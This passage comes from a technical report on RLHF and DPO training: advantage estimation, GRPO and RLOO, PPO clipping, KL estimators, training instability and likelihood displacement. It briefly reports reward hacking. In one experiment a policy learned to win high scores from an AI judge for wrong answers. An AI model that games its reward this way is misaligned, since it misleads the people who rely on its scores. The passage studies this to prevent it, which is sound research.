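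A three-token reply with a final reward of 1.2 can illustrate what λ does if we ignore the penalty. The critic's estimates before the three tokens are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6, so the errors are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.6.

| λ | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

At λ = 0, training lowers the probability of the second token because the critic's estimate fell after it. At λ = 1, each advantage is the final reward minus the critic's estimate at that point, so the second token gets a positive advantage. A small λ reduces noise but makes the advantages depend heavily on the critic. The critic trains on the same batches as the policy, by regression on the rewards that followed.

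### Replacing the critic with other replies

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) sample several replies to each prompt and compare their rewards, so they need no critic. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other replies from each reply's reward. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the whole group, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Both methods give every token in a reply the same advantage.

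| Reward | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.67 | 1.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| 0.6 | −0.13 | −0.25 |
| 0.1 | −0.80 | −1.48 |

Including a reply's own reward in the average only shrinks its advantage, here by a quarter, so the important difference is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Like SWiFt's standardisation, this puts easy and hard prompts on a similar scale but can magnify noise.

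The original GRPO also divides each reply's loss by its length, which weakens the penalty on long bad replies and can encourage them. The variant Dr. GRPO removes both divisions. Shen and colleagues describe two other methods that don't use a critic. ReMax subtracts the reward of a single reply generated by choosing the most probable token at each step, and REINFORCE++ uses a baseline shared across prompts.

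Without a critic, the policy no longer receives separate credit for each token. This is often a small loss for a single chatbot reply, because the reward model gives only one score at the end and the critic has to estimate each token's contribution from it.

### Two different restraints

Sampling is slow, so PPO often makes several updates on each batch. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the replies. PPO corrects for this with the ratio ρ = π(token)/π_old(token), where π_old is the policy that sampled the batch. It then maximises the average of

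min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit.

Suppose ε = 0.2 and a token had a probability of 0.10 when the policy sampled it. Clipping removes the incentive to raise that probability above 0.12 if the token's advantage is positive, or to lower it below 0.08 if the advantage is negative. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the gradient that corrects it is not clipped. On the first update every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect.

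This clip compares the policy with the one that wrote the current batch, whereas the KL penalty compares it with a reference model that normally stays fixed for the whole run. Only the penalty therefore opposes slow drift over many batches. For example, if each batch raises a token's probability by 1%, the clip never takes effect, but after 200 batches the token is 7.3 times as likely as at the start.

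The KL penalty may not prevent an individual destructive update. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), a GRPO run on number puzzles used fresh samples for every update and a KL coefficient of 0.001, but its reward still fell to zero around step 900. According to the paper, this happened because the penalty limits average drift but not drift on the few samples to which the policy is most sensitive. The paper tested only this coefficient, however, and a stronger KL penalty did stabilise a related method that used no importance ratios or clipping.

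The term "KL penalty" adds to the confusion because some methods use one for the second purpose. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained small models from scratch, with no reference model, and penalised divergence from the policy that had sampled the batch. Without that penalty, GRPO's error rose during training when the reward came only at the end. Direct Advantage Regression, described in the previous section, has a separate coefficient for each restraint.

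*OR Else* (2026) points out that PPO's clip does not limit how far the policy can move from the sampling policy. An update driven by other tokens can push a token's probability ratio past the clipping boundary, and the clip then removes that token's gradient without pulling the ratio back. An older method, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), sets an explicit limit on the KL divergence from the sampling policy, but it requires a lot of computation for large networks.

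The ratio is also a poor measure of change when a vocabulary has many rare tokens. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, give the example of a token whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001. Its ratio is 100, which is outside the clip range, although its probability has risen by less than 0.1 percentage points. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 is a change of 19 percentage points, but its ratio of 0.81 is inside the range. Their method instead limits the absolute change in probability, and pushes the probability back when the change exceeds the limit.

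The reference model can also change during training. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) replaced it with the current policy at regular intervals. On summaries of Reddit posts, this raised a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, as judged by a larger reward model, but it didn't help a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. In theory, k rounds of this have the same target as one round with β/k, as with repeated rounds of RWR. But lowering β alone didn't match the result, so the benefit seems to come from how training reaches the target.

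### Estimating KL and choosing where to put it

Nobody can add up the KL divergence over every possible reply, so training code estimates it from sampled tokens. With r = π_ref(token)/π(token), the three common estimates are:

- K1 = −log r
- K2 = (log r)²/2
- K3 = r − 1 − log r

K1 is the log ratio from the penalty example. K1 and K3 both have the correct average over the policy's own samples, but K3 is never negative and varies much less when the two models are close.

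An estimate of the KL penalty can be correct on average and still give the wrong gradient. The developer can subtract the estimate from the reward, as PPO usually does, or add it to the loss and differentiate it, as GRPO usually does. In the second case, automatic differentiation doesn't account for how changing the policy also changes which replies it samples. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found this mistake in several open-source projects and papers.

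The two-reply example from the start of the report shows how much the choice matters. The reference model gives replies A and B probabilities of 0.5 each, and the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The true KL divergence is 0.37. Its gradient with respect to A's logit is 0.20, so a correct penalty lowers that logit and moves the policy back towards the reference model.

| Estimate | Value for A | Value for B | Average | Gradient if in the reward | Gradient if in the loss |
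|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0 |
| K2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| K3 | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 | −0.20 | 0.40 |

K1 works in the reward but has no effect on average in the loss. K3 in the loss moves the policy toward the reference model, but with the gradient of the forward KL, which is twice as large here. K3 in the reward pushes the policy away from the reference model, because it penalises B heavily when B has become rare, which makes B rarer.

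Although K2's average is wrong, it gives the right gradient when used in the loss, as *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* also notes. But when a reply has many tokens, differentiating each token's estimate separately omits that token's effect on later tokens, which is the second mistake Tang and Munos describe.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested K1 and K3 in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with RLOO advantages and a fresh batch for every update.

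- K1 in the reward was stable and gave the best results.
- K3 in the loss was stable but did worse.
- K1 in the loss made several runs unstable, probably because it adds noise without any average pull.
- K3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every β they tried.

At β = 0.05, putting K1 in the reward instead of K3 in the loss improved Qwen's scores by an average of 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training data. For Llama, the gains were about 16% and 4%. Some of this improvement may come from a weaker penalty, since smaller values of β did better and K3 in the loss can constrain the model more strongly at the same β. K1 in the reward is still a sensible default because it is the only one of the four methods whose gradient matches the stated objective. Some libraries need explicit options to use it, so developers should check their settings.

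*Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) gives a less noisy estimate by using the whole next-token distribution at each position instead of just the sampled token.

The placement of the KL penalty also changes the effect of β in GRPO. GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation but doesn't rescale a penalty in the loss, so the effective coefficient is β times that standard deviation. With β = 0.04, it is 0.08 for a prompt whose rewards have a standard deviation of 2, but 0.004 if the standard deviation is 0.1. The penalty therefore restrains the policy least on prompts where the reward model gives the replies similar scores.

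### When the penalty is worth keeping

Much of the evidence for dropping the KL penalty comes from tasks where answers can be checked automatically. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) reports that a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 54.0% accuracy on mathematics without the penalty and 53.4% with it. *Kevin* (2025), which trained a model to write code for graphics processors, found that even a KL coefficient of 0.001 made the reward level off early. Limiting the size of the gradient kept that model stable instead.

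Ackermann and colleagues compared different kinds of reward, choosing the best penalty strength for each model size. They measured instruction following by win rate against reference replies, as judged by GPT-4.1 Nano, and school mathematics by accuracy.

| Task and reward | Qwen2.5 size | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| Instructions, reward model | 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% |
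| Instructions, reward model | 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% |
| Mathematics, automatic check | 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Mathematics, automatic check | 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Mathematics, AI judge | 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Mathematics, AI judge | 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% |

The penalty helped whenever a model supplied the reward, but not when a program checked the answer. The 1.9% result is below the untrained model's 37.5% because the policy learned to earn high scores for wrong answers. These results favour keeping the penalty for conversation. However, the models were small, and GPT-4.1 Nano also supplied the preferences for training the reward model on instructions.

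Penalising large gradients is an alternative to the KL penalty. In the same experiments, it did better than the KL penalty in every row of the table, reaching 59.2% on instructions with the 3-billion-parameter model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) criticises the KL penalty for restraining all changes equally, including those where the reward model is reliable. In its summarisation runs, a larger β kept the policy close to the reference model but also limited exploration.

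### Sources of instability

Four problems account for many failed runs. Each leaves a different trace in the training curves, although they often occur together.

| Problem | What the curves show | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Critic error | A high or rising critic loss, with noisy advantages | Train the critic before the policy, increase λ, or use RLOO or GRPO |
| Poor reward scale | A rapid jump in KL if advantages are too large, or a flat reward if they are too small | Standardise the advantages and use larger batches |
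| Stale samples | More clipped tokens, ratios far from 1, then a sudden drop in reward | Make fewer updates per batch and refresh the sampling model more often |
| Entropy collapse | Falling entropy, followed by a flat reward | Increase β, add a reward for entropy, or raise the upper clip limit |

A critic must predict the final score from an unfinished reply. Shen and colleagues warn that this is especially hard when rewards are sparse or binary. Errors in the critic's predictions directly affect the advantages, so the policy may learn to avoid a good token.

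Rewards on too large a scale act like a small β, while rewards that barely differ can slow training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that the gradient for a prompt vanishes as the variance of its penalised rewards approaches zero. The policy can therefore learn very slowly even from an accurate reward model if that model gives every reply nearly the same score.

Xu and colleagues added the usual remedies to PPO one at a time to measure their effect. The dialogue column gives a 7-billion-parameter Llama model's scores from a separate reward model. The coding column gives the share of introductory programming problems that a 34-billion-parameter model solved within five attempts.

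| Training | Dialogue reward | Coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6% |
| PPO with batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% |
| + standardised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% |
| + slowly updated reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% |

Basic PPO made the coding model much worse, and standardising the advantages reversed nearly all of the decline. The same changes hardly affected dialogue, where basic PPO already worked. A developer training a chatbot may therefore gain little from elaborate tuning once the run is stable.

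Samples can be stale even if the developer makes only one update per batch, because large systems often generate replies and train in parallel, so the policy has changed by the time a reply arrives. Yao and colleagues add that sampling and training software can calculate slightly different probabilities from identical parameters. When Shah and colleagues increased the delay between sampling and training, runs without a KL penalty became unstable, while those with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss remained stable at a β of only 0.005. The penalty can therefore help keep training stable even when the developer trusts the reward.

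Entropy collapse is self-reinforcing in RLOO and GRPO. Once the policy gives nearly the same reply every time, the replies in a group receive nearly the same reward. RLOO's advantages then shrink towards zero, while GRPO amplifies the small differences that remain. If the rewards are exactly equal, the policy learns nothing from that prompt with either method.

The clip can contribute to this collapse. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the clip removes the incentive to raise it further, while one at 0.90 can rise to 1. Some recipes therefore allow a larger increase than decrease, for example by clipping ratios at 0.8 and 1.28.

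The reward can keep rising after people stop seeing any improvement, so a smooth reward curve doesn't rule out failure. Plotting the KL divergence alongside the reward, both before and after subtracting the penalty, at least shows how far the policy has moved from the reference model. In the run where the policy exploited the AI judge's errors, Ackermann and colleagues also saw the gradient grow as accuracy began to fall.

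### Models held in memory

Training a model with the Adam optimiser and 16-bit arithmetic takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimiser data, while running a frozen model takes about 2. The figures in the table are for models with 7 billion parameters each.

| Variant | Trained models | Frozen models | Approximate memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, critic | Reference, reward model | 252 GB |
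| PPO with the critic as a small extra layer on the policy | Policy | Reference, reward model | 140 GB |
| RLOO or GRPO | Policy | Reference, reward model | 140 GB |
| RLOO or GRPO without a KL penalty | Policy | Reward model | 126 GB |
| RLOO or GRPO with an automatic check and no KL penalty | Policy | None | 112 GB |

These totals leave out the working memory for processing text and the extra copy of the policy that many systems use for fast sampling. Removing a separate critic saves 112 GB, but removing the reference model saves only 14 GB, so memory is a weak reason to drop the KL penalty. If the developer trains only a small set of added weights, removing the reference model saves no memory, because switching those weights off turns the policy back into the reference model.

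## Training with direct preference optimisation

DPO uses no critic or separate reward model, so a 7-billion-parameter policy and its reference model need about 126 GB, by the estimate used in the table above. The code is not much longer than SFT code, but the loss is easier to misread because it can fall while the model's replies get worse.

### The loss and the implicit reward

DPO rearranges the formula for the optimal RLHF policy to express the reward in terms of the policy. The normaliser cancels when the reward of one reply in a pair is subtracted from that of the other. Lambert gives the full algebra. The implicit reward of a reply y is β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. The loss for a pair is −log σ(m), where m is the implicit reward of the chosen reply minus that of the rejected one.

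Suppose the reference model gives the chosen reply a log-probability of −120 and the rejected one −110, and training moves them to −118 and −115. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.5, so m = 0.7 and the loss is 0.40, down from 0.69 at the start. The loss has fallen even though the policy still gives the rejected reply the higher probability, because the loss measures only how much the policy has improved on the reference model.

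### The gradient and the role of β

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

−β σ(−m) × [∇ log π(c) − ∇ log π(l)].

A training step raises the log-probability of the chosen reply, as SFT would, and lowers that of the rejected reply in the same way. Both updates are weighted by β σ(−m). At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so m = 0 and σ(−m) = 0.5 for every pair. As in reward model training, the weight then shrinks for pairs ranked correctly and grows for pairs ranked wrongly.

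*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains this in terms of votes. A reply becomes more likely if it wins comparisons more often than the implicit rewards predict, and less likely if it wins less often. If 73% of voters prefer the chosen reply, the two effects balance at m = 1. With a single vote per pair, they never balance, and a model that can memorise the pairs can keep lowering the loss by increasing m.

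β fixes how far the log-probabilities must move to produce a given m. To reach m = 1, the chosen reply has to gain 2 on the rejected one in log-probability when β = 0.5, 10 when β = 0.1 and 100 when β = 0.01. Lambert writes that β sets the KL distance from the reference model explicitly. This is true of the ideal optimum, but with one vote per pair the learning rate and the number of passes matter as well.

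A training run has these steps:

1. Train a model with SFT and freeze a copy as the reference model.
2. Run the reference model on every pair and store the log-probability of each reply, summed over its tokens.
3. Compute the same two sums under the policy for a batch of pairs.
4. Calculate the loss and update the policy, using a low learning rate.
5. At intervals, record the chosen and rejected log-probabilities separately on pairs kept out of training, and read some fresh replies.

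After step 2, the developer can remove the reference model from memory. This frees about 14 GB out of 126 GB when the developer trains every parameter with Adam. Lambert says it halves peak memory, which would be right if the two models took equal space.

### When both replies become less likely

The loss depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards, so very different policies can have the same loss. All three rows below have β = 0.1, m = 2 and a loss of 0.127.

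| Change in chosen log-probability | Change in rejected log-probability | Effect on the chosen reply |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | −10 | 22,000 times more likely |
| −5 | −25 | 148 times less likely |
| −50 | −70 | 5 × 10^21 times less likely |

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) gave the name "likelihood displacement" to runs in which the average log-probability of the chosen replies falls along with the loss.

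Some decline in the average log-probability of the chosen replies is normal. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts an argument that DPO makes it inevitable, which is too strong because the argument covers only chosen replies that resemble the reference model's own samples. They do if the developer first ran SFT on them. The average of log(π/π_ref) over such samples is −KL(reference ‖ policy), which can't be positive. In the houseplant example, moving from the reference model to the optimum for β = 0.5 lowers this average by 0.16, although the expected reward rises.

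Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the replies that gain the lost probability are as good as the chosen reply, and catastrophic if they are much worse. In each run, they trained a model on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

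| Model | Training preference | Preferred token's probability | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", but also Maybe, No and Never |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another form of "no", but also Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "no", but also yes and Yeah |

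A model trained to say "No" rather than "Never" can end up saying "Yes". This can happen because a language model scores each token by the dot product of the token's vector and a context vector. Suppose the token vectors are (2, 0) for No, (2, −1) for Never and (−2, 1) for Yes, and the context vector starts at (1, 0). No and Never each have a probability of about 0.50, and Yes has 0.01. DPO moves the context vector in the direction of No minus Never, which is (0, 1). The component that No and Never share cancels, and the remaining direction happens to raise the score of Yes. The loss falls throughout, but when the context vector reaches (1, 5), No has a probability of 0.27, Never 0.002 and Yes 0.73.

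For longer replies, Razin and colleagues derived the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. It adds up the context vectors along each reply, takes the dot product of the two sums and subtracts the squared length of the chosen reply's sum. A high score means the model represents the two replies similarly. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs, each from a different part of the score's range. The chosen replies lost more probability when the scores were higher, and became more likely with the lowest-scoring pairs. Edit distance, which counts differences in wording, did not predict the drop in probability, although earlier work had named it as the cause.

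A second mechanism, the squeezing effect, occurs after the wording of the two replies diverges. The later tokens of the rejected reply follow text that appears only in that reply, so training lowers their probabilities without directly raising any alternative. Suppose four possible next tokens have probabilities of 70%, 25%, 4% and 1%, and the last belongs to the rejected reply. A gradient step on the token scores that cuts it to 0.04% changes the others to 86%, 12.5% and 1.3%. The most likely token gains 16 percentage points, although the rejected token loses less than one. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports both this effect and a joint decline in the probabilities of chosen and rejected replies in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained on dialogue.

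### A safety failure and the remedies

Razin and colleagues also tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two replies to every request, and refusals counted as better than compliance. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the requests both replies were refusals, so the models mostly learned to prefer one refusal to another, much like a model trained to prefer "No" to "Never".

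Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the collapse and raised the refusal rates. Adding an SFT loss on the chosen replies also prevented it, but improved refusals less. Human-labelled pairs from a range of other models caused no displacement. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often harmless for general instruction-following, which would explain why so many successful models used DPO. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) identifies mathematics as an exception, because few replies are correct and any probability the chosen reply loses is likely to go to wrong ones.

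The other approach is to change the loss. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, prove that the DPO loss also follows from a flawed version of the RLHF objective that penalises drift only on replies in the dataset. If some reply outside the dataset is at least as good as those inside it, every optimum of that version gives each dataset reply at most 37% of its probability under the reference model. The loss therefore allows such a drop, though training may not produce one.

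In their experiment, displacement got worse as training continued. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summaries of Reddit posts for four passes with β = 0.01. Of the chosen replies that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63% became even less likely in each of the next three. They used GPT-4 to compare the trained model's summaries with the starting model's.

| Passes through the data | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
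|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

The proposed SquaredPO loss divides β by π(y)/π_ref(y). A reply that has become 148 times less likely than under the reference model therefore gets a β 148 times as large, which resists further decline in its probability. SquaredPO prevented the deterioration, but its win rate of 51% means that the summaries hardly improved. Stopping DPO after one pass did just as well here.

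Other variants have a mixed record. DPO-Positive adds a penalty when the chosen reply falls below its reference probability, and Cal-DPO is meant to keep the implicit rewards at a realistic level. *PVminerLLM2* (2026) tested both on extracting information from patients' messages, where the chosen and rejected outputs were nearly identical. DPO scored 70% on the main measure, DPO-Positive 72% and Cal-DPO 67%, all below the SFT model's 77%. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared 20 variants on school mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. DPO-Positive solved 53.6% of problems and plain DPO 49.8%. The gap was not statistically significant after correction for the number of variants, but with five runs per variant, the study could easily have missed a real improvement of that size.

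An SFT term is the simplest safeguard. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found that it largely suppressed the fall in chosen log-probability. The term also pulls the policy towards copying the chosen replies, so it makes most sense when those replies are good enough to imitate.

The log-probability of the chosen replies is worth plotting because the loss and the share of pairs ranked correctly both look normal during displacement, when that log-probability falls. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reported the fall on test pairs as well as training pairs. If the fall is large, sampling replies from the model can show which ones have become more likely instead.

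### Does DPO really share RLHF's optimum?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods pursue the same goal only if the reference model is good enough. Let δ be the log-probability of the chosen reply minus that of the rejected one. In logarithms, the earlier formula for the relative probability of two replies at the RLHF optimum becomes

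δ = δ_ref + [r(c) − r(l)]/β,

where δ_ref is the reference model's value. Suppose the reference model favours the worse reply by 15 nats, the unit of natural logarithms, so δ_ref = −15. With a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.1, the reward adds only 10. The optimum is δ = −5, and the worse reply remains 148 times as likely as the better one.

Yang and colleagues claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent if and only if the optimal δ is positive for every pair. When it isn't, they say, RLHF produces a policy that prefers the worse reply as a compromise with the KL penalty, while DPO only trains the policy to improve on the reference model. They call the region between δ_ref and zero the undesirable solution space. For example, a policy in this region with δ = −8 has reduced its loss from 0.69 to 0.40 but still prefers the worse reply.

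In this example, the result of DPO depends on the labels. A reward gap of 1 means that 73% of people prefer the better reply. If the data contain many votes in that proportion, the DPO loss is lowest at m = 1, where δ = −5, which is also the RLHF optimum. According to the paper's appendix, the algebra works whatever the sign of δ. If the data contain only one vote, and it is for the better reply, the loss keeps falling as δ rises past −5 and then past zero, so DPO would favour the better reply more than RLHF does.

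DPO overshoots in the same way when the theorem's condition holds. With δ_ref = 0, RLHF stops at δ = 10, but DPO with one vote does not, because its loss keeps falling as δ grows past 10. The methods differ because DPO treats a single vote as certain, not because the reference model gives the wrong reply a higher probability. So the theorem's condition doesn't distinguish the cases where the methods agree from those where they differ.

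The practical worry about slow progress is sounder. In the example, the weight σ(−m) falls from 0.50 at the start to 0.27 at δ = −5 and 0.18 at δ = 0, which slows training but does not stop it. If the reference model favoured the worse reply by 47 nats, the weight would be only 0.009 by the time δ reached zero, and the policy might well never get past zero.

Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs violated their condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1. δ_ref had a standard deviation of 46.7 nats, while the reward added an average of 0.2. At this β, that average implies a typical reward gap of 0.02, at which people would prefer the chosen reply 50.5% of the time, so the reward scores they used were probably not on the Bradley–Terry scale. If every reward gap were 1 and δ_ref were normally distributed, about 37% of pairs would still violate the condition. But much of the spread in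 δ_ref probably comes from length, since each extra token lowers a reply's log-probability. A model that assigns a long answer a lower probability than a short one doesn't necessarily favour worse answers.

Their remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds γ times the average δ to the RLHF objective. The loss becomes −log σ(m − a), with

a = γ [1/π_ref(c) + 1/π_ref(l)].

The extra margin a keeps the gradient strong for longer. With a = 1, the starting weight is 0.73 instead of 0.50. But the formula is awkward for whole replies. A 300-token reply whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 would add about 50 trillion to the bracket, so a usable version has to work on something like a per-token scale.

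In their main test on everyday requests, CPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 26.6%, against 25.1% for DPO. When they deliberately made the reference model worse by first training it on rejected replies from 20% of the data, CPO reached 27.6% and DPO 17.2%. A developer with a decent SFT model has less to gain from CPO. Lowering β can also help, and in the 15-nat example any β below about 0.067 makes the better reply the more likely one at the optimum.

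### Why the implicit reward generalises less well

After training, a DPO policy can rank new replies by their implicit rewards. An explicit reward model trained on the same pairs usually ranks them more accurately, even though the two can start from the same network and use the same loss. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the gap to the last step in computing the reward. An explicit reward model applies one layer to the network's internal representation of the whole reply. Replies with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so what the model learns about one carries over to the others. An implicit reward is a sum over the probabilities of the reply's particular tokens, so raising it for "You should see a doctor" may not raise it for "It would be wise to get medical advice", and can even lower it.

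The researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models on UltraFeedback, using six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The explicit reward models held up better when the test replies were paraphrased or translated, but the implicit ones did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

Razin and colleagues prove that a DPO policy can learn to judge replies without learning to write good ones. This counts against another explanation, that the policy must learn to write good replies in order to judge them, and writing is harder. A policy can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin of 1 while being at most exp(1/β) times as likely as the reference model to write a correct one. With β = 0.1, this factor is about 22,000. If the reference model produced a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, a policy that ranks perfectly might still produce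 one only once in 45 million.

They confirmed this with a puzzle that asks for a route visiting every point of a network once and returning to the start. The implicit model distinguished valid from invalid routes in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more than the explicit model's 98.0%, but never wrote a valid route. This weakens one explanation of why explicit models are easier to learn. It also means that accuracy on held-out pairs is not enough to monitor DPO, because a model with near-perfect accuracy can still write useless replies.

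Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) found in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* that implicit and explicit reward models also differ in capacity. When they flipped preference labels at random, the implicit model memorised the flipped labels and the explicit one could not. Memorising noise is a drawback with human labels, because many of them are nearly random.

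DP3O trains an explicit reward model on the pairs and uses its predicted probabilities as labels in the DPO loss, mixed in some proportion with the original votes. With predicted labels alone, the gradient weight σ(−m) becomes p − σ(m), where p is the predicted probability that the chosen reply wins. If p = 0.73, training raises the margin m until it reaches about 1 and lowers it beyond that, whereas a single vote sets no finite target.

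### Online and iterated DPO

A developer can also use the reward model to label new replies. Iterated DPO works in rounds:

1. Train a reward model on the original pairs.
2. Have the current policy write several replies to each of a new set of prompts.
3. Take the replies with the highest and lowest rewards as the chosen and rejected reply.
4. Train on these pairs with DPO, then return to step 2.

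Online DPO samples new responses from the current policy for every batch and ranks them with a reward model, so its pairs are never more than a few updates old. People or an AI judge can rank the responses instead, but each label costs more. The developer must also choose the reference model for later rounds. If it is always the original model, β still controls how far the policy moves from that model. Using the previous round's policy instead lets the changes compound from round to round, as they do in RWR.

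Offline DPO can raise the probability of a reply that appears in none of its pairs. Sampling new pairs from the current policy corrects this, because the reply will soon appear among the samples. In the toy example, "Yes" would appear in most new pairs once its probability reached 73%, and would lose to "No". One round of sampling isn't enough, though, since the pairs that made Llama refuse less often were the model's own replies, sampled just before training. As a policy improves, its best and worst replies to a prompt may also become more similar, and pairs of similar replies cause the most displacement.

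Zhang, Zhou and Cai measured the gains and drawbacks on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using a larger reward model in place of human judgement. The win rates are against the SFT model. The last two columns give the results after they reversed a share of the original labels.

| Method | Training time | Win rate | 30% of labels reversed | 45% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 0.92 hours | 78.6% | 66.0% | 52.1% |
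| DP3O | 1.55 hours | 82.7% | 71.4% | 54.2% |
| Iterated DPO, three rounds | 2.67 hours | 84.3% | 67.2% | 16.8% |

With clean labels, iterated DPO overtook the offline version only in its third round. With 45% of labels reversed, it fell below the SFT model in the first round and declined further in each of the next two. Choosing the highest- and lowest-scoring of several replies magnifies the reward model's errors, and later rounds build on the result. Offline DPO, trained on the same bad labels, stayed close to its starting performance. A developer should test the reward model on trusted comparisons before using it to label data. DP3O looks like a reasonable compromise when labels are doubtful or sampling takes too much compute.

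Another way to reduce annotation is to sample new replies for only some prompts. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling*, note that a model's own replies can lack the variety and quality of human-annotated data. Their method, MetaAPO, measures how well the policy fits each offline pair, and a small network converts this measurement into a weight w between 0 and 1. The program samples new replies to the prompt with probability 1 − w, then trains on the offline pair with weight w and the new pair with weight 1 − w. MetaAPO used 42% fewer online annotations and outperformed the other methods they tested.

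However, the check uses the DPO loss, which can be the same whether the chosen reply gained 10 in log-probability or lost 50. MetaAPO could therefore skip the prompts where displacement is worst. It would be easy to also give the small network the change in the chosen reply's log-probability.

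## Comparing the methods on single replies

Reward weighting, DPO and reinforcement learning have each come first in one published comparison and last in another. Most of these comparisons varied other things besides the training method. Often one method started from a more suitable model, or trained on the scores researchers later used to grade it. Allowing for such differences removes much of the disagreement, and training on the model's own recent replies still has a fairly consistent advantage.

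### Does weighting improve on SFT?

RWR did not beat SFT in NVIDIA's 2023 test, though it ought to have, because RWR is SFT with unequal weights. Hu and colleagues started from an SFT model with 8 billion parameters, scored 100,000 replies with a reward model and used the scores in several ways. Filtering kept only the replies with above-average scores. Conditional training put each reply's score in the prompt so the developer could later ask for a high-scoring reply. GPT-4 then graded every model's answers to 160 prompts on a scale from 1 to 10.

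| Method | Average grade |
|---|---|
| RWR with β = 5 | 5.62 |
| Filtering | 6.05 |
| SFT model, no further training | 6.45 |
| PPO | 7.02 |
| Conditional training | 7.06 |

β = 5 made the weights nearly equal on data that included rejected replies. If the standardised rewards followed a bell curve, below-average replies received 42% of the total weight, compared with 50% in unweighted training, and the effective sample size was 96% of the dataset.

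This probably isn't the whole explanation, because filtering removed every below-average reply and still got a lower grade than the SFT model. Many of the 100,000 replies came from the comparison data, and even the better ones may have been worse than the examples used for SFT. Conditional training did as well as PPO with the same replies and scores, so the scores contained useful information. RWR at β = 5 hardly used that information, because its weighting raised the average reward of the training data by only about 0.2 standard deviations, whereas β = 1 would have raised it by 1.

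The grading may also have exaggerated the differences, because GPT-4 graded all five answers together, each labelled with the name of its training method. In one published example, the RWR model answered a question about jobs and automation with only "Technological progress" and got a 4, while the PPO model gave a long list of considerations and got an 8. Human reviewers also put RWR last, but they ranked filtering above SFT.

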